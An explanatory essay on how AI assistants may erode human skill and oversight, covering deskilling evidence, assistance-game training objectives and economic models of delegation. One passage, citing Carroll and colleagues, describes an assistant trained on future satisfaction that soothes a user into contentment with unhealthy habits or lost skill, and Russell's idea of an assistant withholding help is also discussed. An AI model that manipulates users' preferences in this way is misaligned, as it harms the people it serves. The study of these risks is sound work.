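# AI assistants that take over human work and weaken human skill

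## How helpful AI could weaken human skill

AI assistants now write software, draft documents and mark suspicious spots on medical images, usually alongside a person who checks the result and is responsible for it. People who rely on one may lose skills or never acquire them, and may then be less able to notice and correct the AI's mistakes. Researchers in medicine, economics, education and AI safety each study some part of this concern, often called deskilling.

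Suppose a programmer builds appointment software for clinics. For a year she describes each feature she wants, an AI assistant writes the code, and she skims it, runs the tests and approves it. She finishes more than she used to and gets few complaints. Then the software starts booking two patients into the same slot. The assistant proposes several fixes, but none works, so she has to find the fault herself. It is a long-known type of bug in which two booking requests arrive within milliseconds of each other, both read the slot as free, and both write to it. Finding it takes her all night, though a year earlier she would have suspected it within minutes.

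In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) list three situations that put an engineer in her position: the code is wrong or insecure, the request falls outside the model's training data, or the assistant is unavailable. They add that human skill is most valuable at the limits of the AI's competence, which people encounter less and less often as the AI takes over routine work.

Some of the programmer's trouble may have nothing to do with lost skill. Anyone works slowly in code that somebody else wrote, and she wrote none of this code. To find out whether she has become a worse programmer, her employer would have to compare how she handles unfamiliar code today with how she handled it a year ago, and hardly any employer has a record of the earlier performance.

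### Four links

The worry is a chain of four claims, and different evidence bears on each.

1. The assistant takes over part of the work. This is false wherever people ignore its suggestions, or use it only to look things up. Company statements and logs of who wrote what are the natural evidence, along with theory about what an assistant learns to do when its training rewards a finished task.
2. The person practises less. An assistant can take over a great deal without this happening. If it writes the dull parts and the programmer spends the saved hours hunting faults, she gets more practice at hunting faults than before. Evidence here would be records of what people do with their time: how much they write, edit and debug by hand, or how many cases a doctor still reads alone.
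3. Skill falls, or never forms. Less practice need not lead to this either, since some skills survive long neglect and a person may learn from reading good code. Only tests of people working without the AI can settle the matter, ideally with a comparison group that never had it.
4. The person oversees the AI less well. Checking may draw on different abilities from doing, and a team can lean on automated tests or a second reviewer. The direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant known errors in the AI's output and count how many people catch.

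Someone who thinks each of the four claims is 80% likely, given that the earlier ones are true, should think the whole chain is about 41% likely. So they can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion. But the fourth claim can be true without the middle two, because a fully skilled person who has stopped paying attention is also a poor overseer.

### Losing a skill and never having it

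Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, published in June 2026, describes a case that predates today's AI assistants. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who researches information systems at Helsinki's Hanken School of Economics, studied accountants who had worked with an automated accounting system for more than a decade. Once the system was gone, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks in their job.

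Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because the AI did the work that would have taught it. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, a paper on the training of doctors, mention a second-year resident whose AI-written clinical note was flawless in structure and detail, and who struggled to explain the reasoning in it when someone asked. (One anecdote, of course. The resident might have struggled anyway.)

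Researchers can measure deskilling by comparing a person's current performance with her earlier performance. If someone never had the skill, researchers need to compare her with similar learners who didn't use the AI.

Tsim and colleagues also use the word "mis-skilling" for a flawed skill that is mistaken for real learning. They cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues (2026) in which medical students saw misleading AI-generated explanations. The students' diagnoses were less accurate than with no explanation, and their confidence no longer matched their accuracy.

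Cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to a tool to save effort, does not automatically cause either loss. A driver who follows satellite navigation, for example, offloads route-finding. According to Rinta-Kahila, such systems have eroded people's ability to navigate, but many drivers would probably accept that because the tool rarely fails and a wrong turn does little harm. Losing a skill matters more where someone must take over when the tool fails, or judge whether it has failed.

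That second job is human oversight, which means monitoring, checking, correcting or stopping an AI system. The programmer who approves the assistant's code is doing this job. Singh and colleagues give the examples of a radiologist who rules on what an algorithm has flagged and a remote specialist who advises a driverless Waymo car on an ambiguous stretch of road.

### Why good results with the AI prove little

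Joint task success is how well the person and the AI complete a task together, whoever does the work. It is easy to confuse with unassisted performance, which is how well the person does the task without the AI. The clinic software company sees joint task success every day but almost never sees unassisted performance.

A small calculation shows how far apart they can drift. Singh and colleagues put a worker's skill $s$ on a scale from 0 to 1, as the rate at which she gets work done correctly on her own, so $s$ is a measure of unassisted performance. On the same scale the AI has a capability $\alpha$, its output when it functions, and it fails with probability $\pi$. Suppose the worker leaves everything to the AI and steps in only when it fails. Average output is then

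$$(1-\pi)\,\alpha + \pi s.$$

In an invented example, the AI delivers 0.95 when it works and fails 2% of the time, and the worker's skill starts the year at 0.80. Average output is 0.947. By the end of the year her skill has halved to 0.40, and average output is 0.939. A manager is unlikely to notice a drop of less than one point. If a new version of the AI meanwhile raises $\alpha$ to 0.97, average output rises to about 0.959, higher than at the start of the year, even though she has lost half her skill. Her skill affects average output only when the AI fails, so the more reliable the AI is, the less the company's figures depend on her skill.

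Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, told Scientific American that people with AI can perform at a high level because they are "basically borrowing skills from the AI". Measuring the joint success of worker and AI more carefully would not separate the worker's own skill from the borrowed skill, because the result combines both in one number.

Asking people about their skills can't replace testing them. In a 2019 study by Cleary and colleagues, cited by Tsim and colleagues, 157 first-year medical students worked through simulated patients, and between 95% and 98% of them overestimated how well they had done. The study didn't involve AI, but people are poor judges of their own performance. The same caution applies to surveys about deskilling. Singh and colleagues cite a Boston Consulting Group survey (2026) in which about half of business leaders said they already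 observe it, and Scientific American reports another in which 77% of US physicians worry about losing skills by relying too much on AI. These surveys are a good reason to measure skill, but they only record what people say they observe or worry about.

So a test of skill has to exclude the AI, as it did when researchers at the AI company Anthropic quizzed software engineers after a coding task. Even then, a person who does badly may have lost the skill, be trying less hard, or be out of practice with a routine they have not used for months. Any of these could explain why experienced endoscopists found fewer precancerous growths without their AI than they did before they had it.

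### Three reviewers and one missed error

The same difficulty arises in oversight, where a missed error can have quite different causes. Suppose the assistant at the clinic software company writes a function that shows patients their appointment history. The function checks that the user is logged in but not that the history belongs to that user, so any patient can read anyone else's by changing a number in the address bar. Three reviewers each approve the function.

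Ruth approves the AI assistant's change after ten seconds because the last two hundred were fine and she has a meeting. This is an example of automation complacency, in which people check an automated system too little because it usually works.

Omar reads the function and stops at the right place, but the assistant has left a note under the code that another part of the system handles permissions. The note is wrong, and Omar could have checked it in a minute, but he trusts it over his own doubt. This is automation bias, which includes both following a system's wrong advice and missing problems it fails to flag.

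Lena reads every line and distrusts the assistant on principle, but she finds nothing wrong because she doesn't know that checking who someone is and checking what they may see are separate jobs. She is deskilled if she has forgotten this, or never-skilled if she never learned it.

In the company's records, Ruth, Omar and Lena each approved a change with a security hole, so the company would need an experiment to tell them apart. It could first give each reviewer the function without the assistant's note, say that it has a security hole, and ask them to find it. Ruth and Omar would find it, but Lena wouldn't. The company could then restore the ordinary review conditions and remove only the note. Omar would catch the error, but Ruth would miss it because she still wouldn't look.

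An employer should respond differently to each of these problems. Ruth needs to do fewer reviews, or to know that some of them contain planted errors. Omar might do better if he had to write down his own verdict before seeing the assistant's. These measures wouldn't help Lena, who needs practice.

In real people, these problems can overlap. A radiologist who passes over a tumour because the software did not mark it may be both complacent and biased, and researchers may not be able to separate the two. Weak skill also contributes to deference, since a person who cannot judge the code has a decent reason to accept the AI's output. Tsim and colleagues cite Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) and Fernandes and colleagues (2026) for the finding that people catch fewer AI errors as they rely on AI more, while their confidence does not drop. That is bad for oversight, but it does not by itself prove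 lost skill, because it fits a workforce of people like Ruth or Omar as well as one of people like Lena.

### How much work has moved to AI

The first claim in the chain is the easiest to document, at least for software. On 22 April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generates 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approve, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The share was 50% in autumn 2025 and 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

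Google's 75% figure covers only new code at one company, and that company sells AI. The blog post *Google's 75% AI-Generated Code Claim Hides the Real Shift* (2026) points out that Google has not explained whether it counts lines, suggestions or whole changes. A broader survey by Sonar, a company that makes code-checking software, produced a lower figure. According to EconoTimes, the 1,149 technology professionals surveyed estimated that, on average, AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. That figure covers a different year, uses a looser definition and relies on people's guesses about their own work.

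Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that some components of AI research and development are becoming automated while humans remain involved. This is compatible with the 75% figure, which is a share of code classified by who produced it. A programmer who tells an assistant what to build and then corrects its work has contributed to the code, even if the assistant wrote every line.

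Writing code is also only one stage of making software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that large gains at the coding stage shrink on the way to released products, because human work at other stages limits them. Across four app marketplaces, they found a moderate rise in the number of new apps but no rise in total usage. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means one is a poor replacement for the other. For illustration, if AI and human effort have equal weight in the standard production formula with that elasticity, even an unlimited supply of AI effort raises output by only about 26% when human effort stays the same.

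People still do plenty of the work in software, but a share of code can't show whether it is the kind of work that would have kept the clinic programmer able to find her double booking. A person who steers a change may have traced the logic line by line, or may have typed two sentences and pressed a button.

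## Why training for joint success shifts work to the AI

Part of the shift comes from people, because typing a two-sentence request takes less effort than writing a function. Training can also shift work to the AI. Developers adjust an assistant to score well on an objective, and if that objective is joint task success, it gives no credit for work that a person does herself to stay good at it.

The assistance game is a formal model in which a person and an assistant share a goal that only the person knows at the start. It is useful for checking this claim because it puts the whole objective into one formula. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the model under that name. The work was meant to keep machines from pursuing the wrong goal and wasn't about human skill.

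### How the game works

A state $s$ describes the situation at one step, such as a half-finished document. The person and the assistant each pick an action, $a^H$ and $a^R$, from their own sets of actions, and the two actions together determine how likely each possible next state is. Both players receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $\theta$ encodes the goal. The person knows $\theta$, but the assistant has only a probability distribution over possible goals, which it narrows down by observing what she does.

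Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, add up these rewards over all steps to get the total that the players try to maximise. With $r_t$ for the reward that both receive at step $t$, the total is

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\right].$$

Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are policies, meaning rules for choosing actions, and $T$ is the last step. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over possible goals and over chance. To train an assistant, researchers fix a model of the person, $\pi_H$, and search for the $\pi_R$ that maximizes $J$.

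The formula does not include who did the work, so the assistant gains nothing by taking over a step that the person would have done equally well and fast. Work moves to the assistant when that raises the total, for instance because the assistant makes fewer mistakes or because two builders finish sooner than one. By contrast, Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own actions could give it an incentive to stop the person from acting.

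The best strategy in the game can even involve accepting a loss now so that the robot learns what the person wants. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items of office supplies while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. Two staples would be worth 1.02, and one of each only 1.00. But if she makes two staples, the robot will make 90 staples, worth 45.9, whereas if she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does better overall by making one of each, even though she loses 0.02 at first.

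In that example, the robot is the one that learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without a separate reward term for either. The robot has no similar reason to let the human practise unless her skill can change and that change affects the reward.

### A report with 100 parts

In an invented example, a person and an AI write a report with 100 parts every month. The AI gets 95% of its parts right and the person gets 80% of hers right, so each part left to her lowers the expected number of correct parts in that month's report by 0.15.

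Suppose that each part she writes herself also raises her accuracy next month by 0.02, or two percentage points. (That is generous, and it can hold only for the first few parts, since ten of them would already take her to 100%.) If the AI is still there next month, it writes everything and her improvement adds nothing to the report. If it is gone, she writes all 100 parts and gets two more of them right. With $p$ as the chance of losing the AI, practice pays when

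$$2p > 0.15, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 7.5\%.$$

The threshold depends heavily on how fast she learns. At a gain of 0.002 per part, it rises to 75%.

A training objective that covers only this month's report leaves out the $2p$. We should expect an assistant trained on it to write all 100 parts, even if everyone knows that the assistant will be gone next month.

A longer objective doesn't help by itself. Call her skill $k$ now and $k'$ after she has written one more part, and let $V(k)$ be the total reward to expect from next month on if her skill is $k$. Leaving her a part then changes the total by

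$$-0.15 + \gamma\,[V(k') - V(k)].$$

If the model of the person is fixed, $k'$ equals $k$ whatever the assistant does, so the bracket is zero and only the loss of 0.15 remains. Even if developers extended the objective over ten years, the simulated person would still get 80% of parts right in the tenth year, despite having written none in between.

### Building houses in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants for a game of this kind in a version of Minecraft, the block-building video game. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person sees the blueprint. Either can place or break blocks, and both gain a point for each correct action and lose a point for each wrong one. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, so the assistant has to guess the plan from what the person builds.

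Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict the finished house and the person's next action, then searches through possible sequences of moves, as a chess program does. One version of the simulated person imitated recordings of human players, and a second added some planning to the imitation so that it built at about the speed of real people. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried PPO, a standard trial-and-error algorithm.

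| Simulated person | Assistant | Person's building actions | House completed | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 200 | 70.8% | – |
| Imitation | PPO | 203 | 71.6% | 0% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 158 | 79.8% | 27.0% |
| Imitation with planning | None | 245 | 90.0% | – |
| Imitation with planning | AssistanceZero | 179 | 92.6% | 26.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the imitation model simulating the person took 42 fewer actions, and the pair finished more of the house. By subtraction, the share of the house that the simulated person built fell from about 71% to about 53%. Laidlaw and colleagues count this as success, writing that the pair should ideally complete at least as much of the goal with fewer human actions. That is the right measure for someone who wants a house, but someone who wants to become a better builder loses the practice those 42 actions would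 have given.

The PPO assistant had the same shared reward but built nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues think this happened because the reward signal was too noisy. In their view, an assistant that doesn't know the plan mostly loses points when it places blocks, so it learned to leave them alone. A joint objective therefore moves work to the AI only when the AI is good enough to do it, which fits the idea that the problem grows as assistants improve.

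Two features of the set-up match the report example. The model of the person stays the same from one house to the next, so the assistant can't make her better or worse at building later houses. And the discount factor is 0.95 per step, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.6% as much as an immediate one. That discount is sensible for placing blocks, but if it applied to each part of the report, the two extra correct parts next month would be worth about 0.002 at the start of this month, and practice wouldn't be worthwhile even if the AI were certain to disappear.

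AssistanceZero also helped real people. Sixteen players each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert.

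Players get faster when they build the same house repeatedly, so the researchers varied the order to keep this learning from distorting the comparison. That was reasonable in a study of helpfulness, but a study of skill would have to measure the learning. It would need to test whether people who had built with the assistant then built worse alone than people who hadn't.

### Ratings and simulated conversations

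Most chatbots have not been trained with an assistance game. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare alternative replies and training makes the preferred kind more likely. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, the conversations being compared differ only in the assistant's last message. So the objective covers a single reply, an even shorter span than a game that runs until the house is finished.

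When a student asks why her proof fails, an AI could give her a corrected proof or suggest that she look again at the fourth line. A rater who sees only these two replies may well prefer the corrected proof, because the benefit of the hint comes later, when the student has found the mistake. A company could tell its raters to favour hints, but they would still have to guess what the student learns.

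Some newer methods score whole conversations. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) had one language model play the user while another learned to assist, and rewarded replies for how the next few turns would go. The score combined success at the task with a rating for interactivity, minus a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write. The trained assistant asked more questions about what people wanted. In a test with 201 people who were writing documents, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time they spent fell by 10.4%. This assistant is a better collaborator than one that guesses wrong, and it keeps the user involved in deciding what to write, but its training also rewarded it for reducing the user's effort.

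The choice of simulated user affects how well a trained assistant does with real people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants in conversations of at most five exchanges, which AI judges scored at the end. When the simulator was a language model playing the part of a user, the trained assistant did no better than the untrained one with real people, winning 51% of comparisons. When the simulator had learned from real users' messages, the trained assistant won 58%. This simulator wrote more like a real user, but it never came back a month later having forgotten how to do something. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also has no returning users, and evaluates its assistants by how many items on a task checklist their replies satisfy.

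*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes current AI systems as "optimized only for short-term helpfulness", which is accurate for these training methods.

### What if the assistant knows that people learn?

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped develop assistance games, argued in 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach* (2020) that people don't want to become feeble and dependent. A machine that served their preferences would therefore protect their abilities too. It would sometimes refuse to help, as parents stop tying a child's shoelaces once the child is old enough.

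In the report example, suppose the person values the skill she gains from practising one part as much as $v$ correct parts. Practice is then worthwhile when $2p + v > 0.15$, where $p$ is the chance of losing the AI. If that chance is 5%, she only has to value the skill at more than 0.05 correct parts. But the value she places on skill has no effect on the assistant's choices if its model of her is fixed, because nothing it does can change her skill in that model. The assistant needs a model in which she can learn and forget, and an objective that covers enough time to include the result.

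The formal framework allows for both. Its states can contain anything, including a person's skill, which could then affect how likely her actions are to succeed. So the problem comes mainly from the short horizon and the fixed human model, and researchers have already tried changing the human model.

Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, simulated people steering a robot arm with the robot's help. In one task, a person wants to put an object in one of three trays and hasn't noticed that only one has room. The robot was rewarded for the task and penalized for departing from the person's commands, but it got no reward for teaching. A robot that took her learning into account helped more at the start, which changed her mind about the tray. It then helped less, and the task went better overall. A robot that assumed she couldn't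 learn pulled against her for a while and then carried out her commands. So a robot with a joint objective can end up teaching if its model of the person includes learning.

In this simulation, overriding the person carried a penalty, so the AI did better by teaching her early and intervening less later. But an AI that can write parts of a report with almost no effort doesn't have that reason to make its user independent.

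*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) simulates a person who repeatedly chooses among four options and gradually learns which has the highest payoff, while a robot sees her choices but not the payoffs. Four of the five kinds of simulated learner did worse with a robot that assumed they already knew the best option than with no robot. In a variant where the robot could either act or let the person act, a robot that modelled her learning first tried the options so that she could see their payoffs. It then let her choose, which revealed what she had learned, and made the remaining choices itself.

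That robot taught her only as much as the joint reward required. The report-writing AI would behave similarly. If there is a 5% chance that she loses access to the AI, and she doesn't value the skill for its own sake, even a perfect assistant would let her skill decline. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what she wants and whether the 5% estimate is right.

The assistant would also need an accurate model of how people learn. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) simulates one plausible rule, in which people learn a lot from unaided work, learn a little from assisted work and lose skill through repeated reliance on AI. That rule is an assumption, and records of ordinary AI use may be a poor way to check it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period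 with AI help. For those who had asked for help, predictions based on their assisted work overestimated how well they would do alone. An assistant whose model was fitted to such records would likewise overestimate people's skill.

Her wish to stay skilled is hard to observe as well. In Russell's scheme, human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about preferences. If she accepts every part the AI offers to write, an assistant that takes her behaviour at face value will infer that she doesn't care about practice, though she may care a lot and have a deadline. Developers could avoid some of this guesswork by adding a term for learning to the objective, as *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) does for shared control. Another way is to reward empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can influence what happens next.

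Finally, a longer horizon carries its own risk, because an assistant can help to change what a person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. Its training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health works better than nagging her about food, so she ends up content but unhealthy. An assistant could treat a person's wish to stay skilled in the same way, by making her comfortable with not being able to do her job alone. Short horizons rule out some slow kinds of influence but also hide long-term harms, and Carroll and colleagues found no choice of horizon that reliably avoids both problems. Holding the assistant to the wishes she had at the start isn't enough either, because it might then keep making her write parts of reports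 by hand years after she had sensibly stopped caring about the skill.

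## Economic models of delegation and skill loss

An assistant trained on a fixed model of its user does not account for changes in her skill. In several economic models, by contrast, a worker or her employer knows how AI use will affect her skill when deciding how much AI to use. They may still choose to let her skill decline.

### Output now and skill later

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model one worker with skill $S$. She uses AI with an intensity $u$ that runs from 0 (not at all) to 1 (for everything), and her output is

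$$y = (1-u)S + (\alpha + \beta S - \gamma u)\,u.$$

The first term is what she produces herself, and the second is what she produces with AI. Part of the gain from AI, $\alpha$, is the same whatever her skill, as when a tool writes a standard letter that needs no correction. (In the earlier formula for the clinic company, $\alpha$ stood for the AI's capability.) Another part, $\beta S$, grows with her skill, because an expert can catch and fix more of the AI's mistakes. The $\gamma$ term makes each further increase in use worth less than the one before.

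Her skill changes over time according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \kappa\,[\bar S(1-u) - S].$$

Here $\bar S$ is her potential, the skill level she reaches if she always works unaided, and $\kappa$ is the speed of both learning and forgetting. If she keeps $u$ constant, her skill moves towards $\bar S(1-u)$, so someone who hands over everything eventually has no skill left. With $\kappa = 0.3$ per year, half of any change in skill happens within 2.3 years.

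Suppose a worker is at her full potential of 1, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ also equal 1. She discounts the future at a rate $\delta$ of 0.1, so output a year from now counts for about 10% less than output today. Without AI, she produces 1 every year. With AI, her output simplifies to $S + u - u^2$ because $\beta = 1$.

How much AI should she use? An extra unit of skill adds one unit of output per year, but it fades at a rate of 0.3 and she discounts at a rate of 0.1, so its total value is $1/(0.3+0.1) = 2.5$. Each unit of AI use costs her 0.3 units of skill per year, worth $0.3 \times 2.5 = 0.75$. The immediate gain from a little more AI is $1 - 2u$. She should therefore increase her use until

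$$1 - 2u = 0.75, \quad \text{which gives } u = 0.125.$$

Her output jumps from 1 to about 1.11 on the day she adopts AI. Then her skill declines towards 0.875, and her output falls with it. After about 6.9 years she produces less than she did before AI, and her output ends up at about 0.98.

She was still right to adopt AI by her own standards, because the discounted total of her output is about 10.16, compared with 10 if she had never used it. The early gains outweigh a small permanent loss that begins seven years later. Telling her about the risk to her skill wouldn't change her decision, because she has already taken it into account. Her employer could watch her output for six years without seeing anything wrong.

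The outcome depends on how good the AI is. In this example, she doesn't use it if $\alpha$ is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1.25 she uses it and eventually produces less than she did without it, which Caosun and Aral call steady-state loss. Above 1.25 her long-run output is higher than it was without AI, and from 2.75 she hands all her work to the AI. The range with steady-state loss exists only because she discounts the future. As $\delta$ approaches zero, both ends of the range approach 1 and the range vanishes.

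### The augmentation trap

A worker who decides how much she uses AI can always choose not to use it, so by her own reckoning she can't end up worse off than without it. The augmentation trap arises when someone else decides for her and her discounted lifetime total falls below what it would have been without AI.

One cause is a manager's short time horizon. Caosun and Aral use a discount rate of 0.33 to represent a manager who expects to stay about three years. In their worked example, this manager would set AI use at about 0.26, roughly double what the worker would choose.

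| Who sets AI use | AI use | Output at first | Output falls below 1 after | Long-run skill | Long-run output | Worker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no AI) | 0 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| The worker | 0.125 | 1.11 | 6.9 years | 0.875 | 0.98 | 10.16 |
| Manager with a three-year horizon | 0.26 | 1.19 | 4.5 years | 0.74 | 0.93 | 9.97 |

Output rises by 19% at first and stays above its old level for four and a half years, by which time the manager has probably left. The worker's total is only 0.3% lower than without AI, so the trap is mild, but it worsens as the manager's horizon shortens. A manager who cared only about current output would set AI use at 0.5, and the worker would end up producing 0.75, with a total of 8.75. An assistant trained only on the success of the current task would make the same choice if it controlled how the work was divided.

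The other cause is that skill can have value to the worker outside her present job. She might use it to find another employer, work on side projects, or understand things for herself. Suppose the manager is as patient as she is and sets AI use at 0.125. If each unit of skill is worth more than a sixth of a unit of output per year to her outside her job, she is worse off than she would be without AI. Caosun and Aral give the example of a software engineer in a city with many employers, who has more reason to resist losing portable skills than one in a company town.

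One proposal is to pay managers partly according to how skilled their workers are several years later, much as some companies can reclaim bonuses when a decision turns out badly. Companies would then have to measure how well workers perform without AI, which few do.

The trap can also widen the gap between workers. When $\beta$ is above 1, skilled workers gain more from AI and use it more. As their skill declines they use it less, which lets the skill recover. When $\beta$ is below 1, less skilled workers use AI more, lose skill and then have reason to use it even more. If this effect is strong enough, workers with the same potential diverge permanently, with some reaching that potential and others ending with no skill. In one example, the dividing line is a skill level of one third of their potential. That figure matches the case of a decision-maker who puts no value on future skill, so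 the line would presumably be lower for a patient one. Near the line, a slightly more impatient manager can cause a worker who would have become an expert to depend entirely on AI.

Caosun and Aral have partly checked the distinction between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ against experiments. Ratings of how much judgment an occupation requires separated three studies in which AI helped weaker workers most from two in which it helped stronger workers most. But this evidence only concerns who benefits at first. Testing the predictions about skill would require following workers for years.

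### If assisted work teaches something

The model makes the strong assumption that only unaided work builds skill, and the results of the worked example are sensitive to it. If work done with AI instead teaches a fifth as much as work done alone, the worker raises her AI use from 0.125 to 0.2. Her long-run output is then exactly 1, so the steady-state loss disappears. Her skill settles at 0.84, lower than before, because she uses more AI now that it reduces her learning less. If assisted work teaches half as much as unaided work, her long-run output is about 1.06.

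Caosun and Aral acknowledge that AI use might build skill, or build different skills. A programmer who no longer writes routine code may become less fluent in a language but better at designing systems. Their model has only one kind of skill, so she would count as deskilled in it.

Caosun and Aral show that, for a wide range of output and learning rules, a little AI use lowers long-run output whenever the immediate gain is smaller than the output that the lost skill would have produced. This result still requires AI use to reduce skill. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) study workers who choose how much effort to put in, and also find that more AI assistance can lower productivity, either when skill responds to AI use or when the AI is unreliable.

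AI quality also stays fixed in the worked example, though real systems keep improving. If $\alpha$ rises from 1 to 1.5, the worker raises her AI use to 0.375, her long-run output is about 1.05, and her skill falls to 0.625. Better AI therefore removes the loss of output but makes the loss of skill worse, so people cannot rely on falling output as a sign of skill loss.

Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, extends the model to a firm with junior and senior staff and an AI that covers more tasks every year. Juniors become seniors only by practising on the shrinking set of tasks that the AI can't yet do. In the main scenario, the firm loses no output until 2032, when it no longer has enough seniors, but loses 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. The firm's capacity for work that the AI doesn't cover shrinks much sooner. These dates are only as reliable as the model's inputs, and Catrinescu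 assumes the speed of AI adoption rather than deriving it.

### Skill as a fallback

In Caosun and Aral's model, the AI always works. Singh and colleagues model an AI that sometimes fails, as in the earlier formula for the clinic company, and they treat improvements in capability and reliability separately. Their AI outperforms the worker, and the firm chooses how much of the task to route through her, which they call engagement. Engaging her lowers output today, so the firm does it only for the sake of her future skill.

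Workers lose skill when the AI does the task, and they learn most from an AI that sometimes works and sometimes fails. They then have good output to learn from and also some occasions to work alone. With $\pi$ again as the probability of failure, $\phi$ as the rate of learning and $\varepsilon$ as the rate of forgetting, the engagement that keeps skill constant is

$$h = \frac{\varepsilon}{\phi\pi + \varepsilon}.$$

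In one of the paper's numerical examples, $\phi$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.3. To preserve the worker's skill, the firm has to route 57% of the work through her if the AI fails 45% of the time, and 97% if it fails 2% of the time. With a more reliable AI, the firm thus has to give her more of the work to preserve a skill it needs less often.

The model has two periods. In the first, a firm whose workers can't leave raises their skill to a target level and no further. It gives the least skilled workers the most engagement because they learn the most from each hour of it, and because pay rises ever more steeply with skill, so a small improvement in a weak worker adds little to the wage bill. In the second period, the firm has no future to prepare for, so it lets the AI do everything it can.

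In the example just mentioned, the AI's capability in the first period is 0.5 and the target is about 0.25. Workers whose skill starts below about 0.22 get full engagement, and those above about 0.29 get none. These figures assume that the AI will fail 35% of the time in the second period. If the firm expects a failure rate of 25%, the target drops to about 0.02 and nobody gets any engagement. The AI's future capability makes no difference, since the worker's skill matters only when the AI isn't working.

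In this model, the firm loses only output when the AI fails. A clinic that could also lose patients when its booking system failed would have a reason to keep more skill in reserve. The firm in the model also always knows when the AI has failed. The model therefore leaves out wrong answers that look right, a problem that depends on how well people can check the AI's work.

If workers can move between two firms that pay the same wage for the same skill, each firm can attract workers by offering jobs that teach them more. Such jobs are most valuable to workers just below the AI's level, because an increase in skill raises their future pay the most. A firm also loses the least by giving work to them instead of the AI, since their work is nearly as good. Competition may therefore lead a firm that would have invested in its least skilled workers to invest in those just below the AI's level instead.

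This happens only if workers care enough about what a job teaches them. If they respond only weakly, firms at first invest less in skill than a firm whose workers can't leave, because a competitor may get the benefit.

Mobility also changes the effect of better AI. In the second period, a more capable AI leads firms to engage workers more, because people in this model learn in proportion to how far they lag behind it. Greater reliability can raise or lower engagement, and in one example engagement peaks when the AI fails about half the time. That peak weakened or disappeared when Singh and colleagues assumed instead that people learn only from working with a functioning AI or only from covering for its failures.

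### Can a population regain its skills?

In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker who gives up AI regains half of her lost skill in 2.3 years. But she has to choose to give it up, and other people's choices may affect hers. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) simulates a population in which people tend to copy more successful peers. People who work without AI receive a benefit equal to their skill, which rises towards 1 with practice, while people who use AI receive a fixed benefit $b$ and their skill falls towards 0.

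A population of experts takes up AI only if $b$ is greater than 1, because experts earn 1 without it. But once everyone depends on AI, people don't go back as soon as $b$ drops below 1. With Lambiotte's standard settings, they go back only when it drops below 0.32. If $b$ is 0.6, for example, everyone can be stuck earning 0.6 when they would all earn 1 as experts.

The first person to give up AI starts with almost no skill, so she earns little and others have little reason to copy her. She may well return to AI before she has relearned enough. Independent work spreads only if each person who gives up AI persuades, on average, more than one AI user to do the same before she returns to AI. Lambiotte shows that this happens only if her average skill while working alone is higher than $b$. When people relearn twice as fast, independent work can spread at values of $b$ up to 0.49 instead of 0.32.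 The speed of forgetting doesn't affect this limit.

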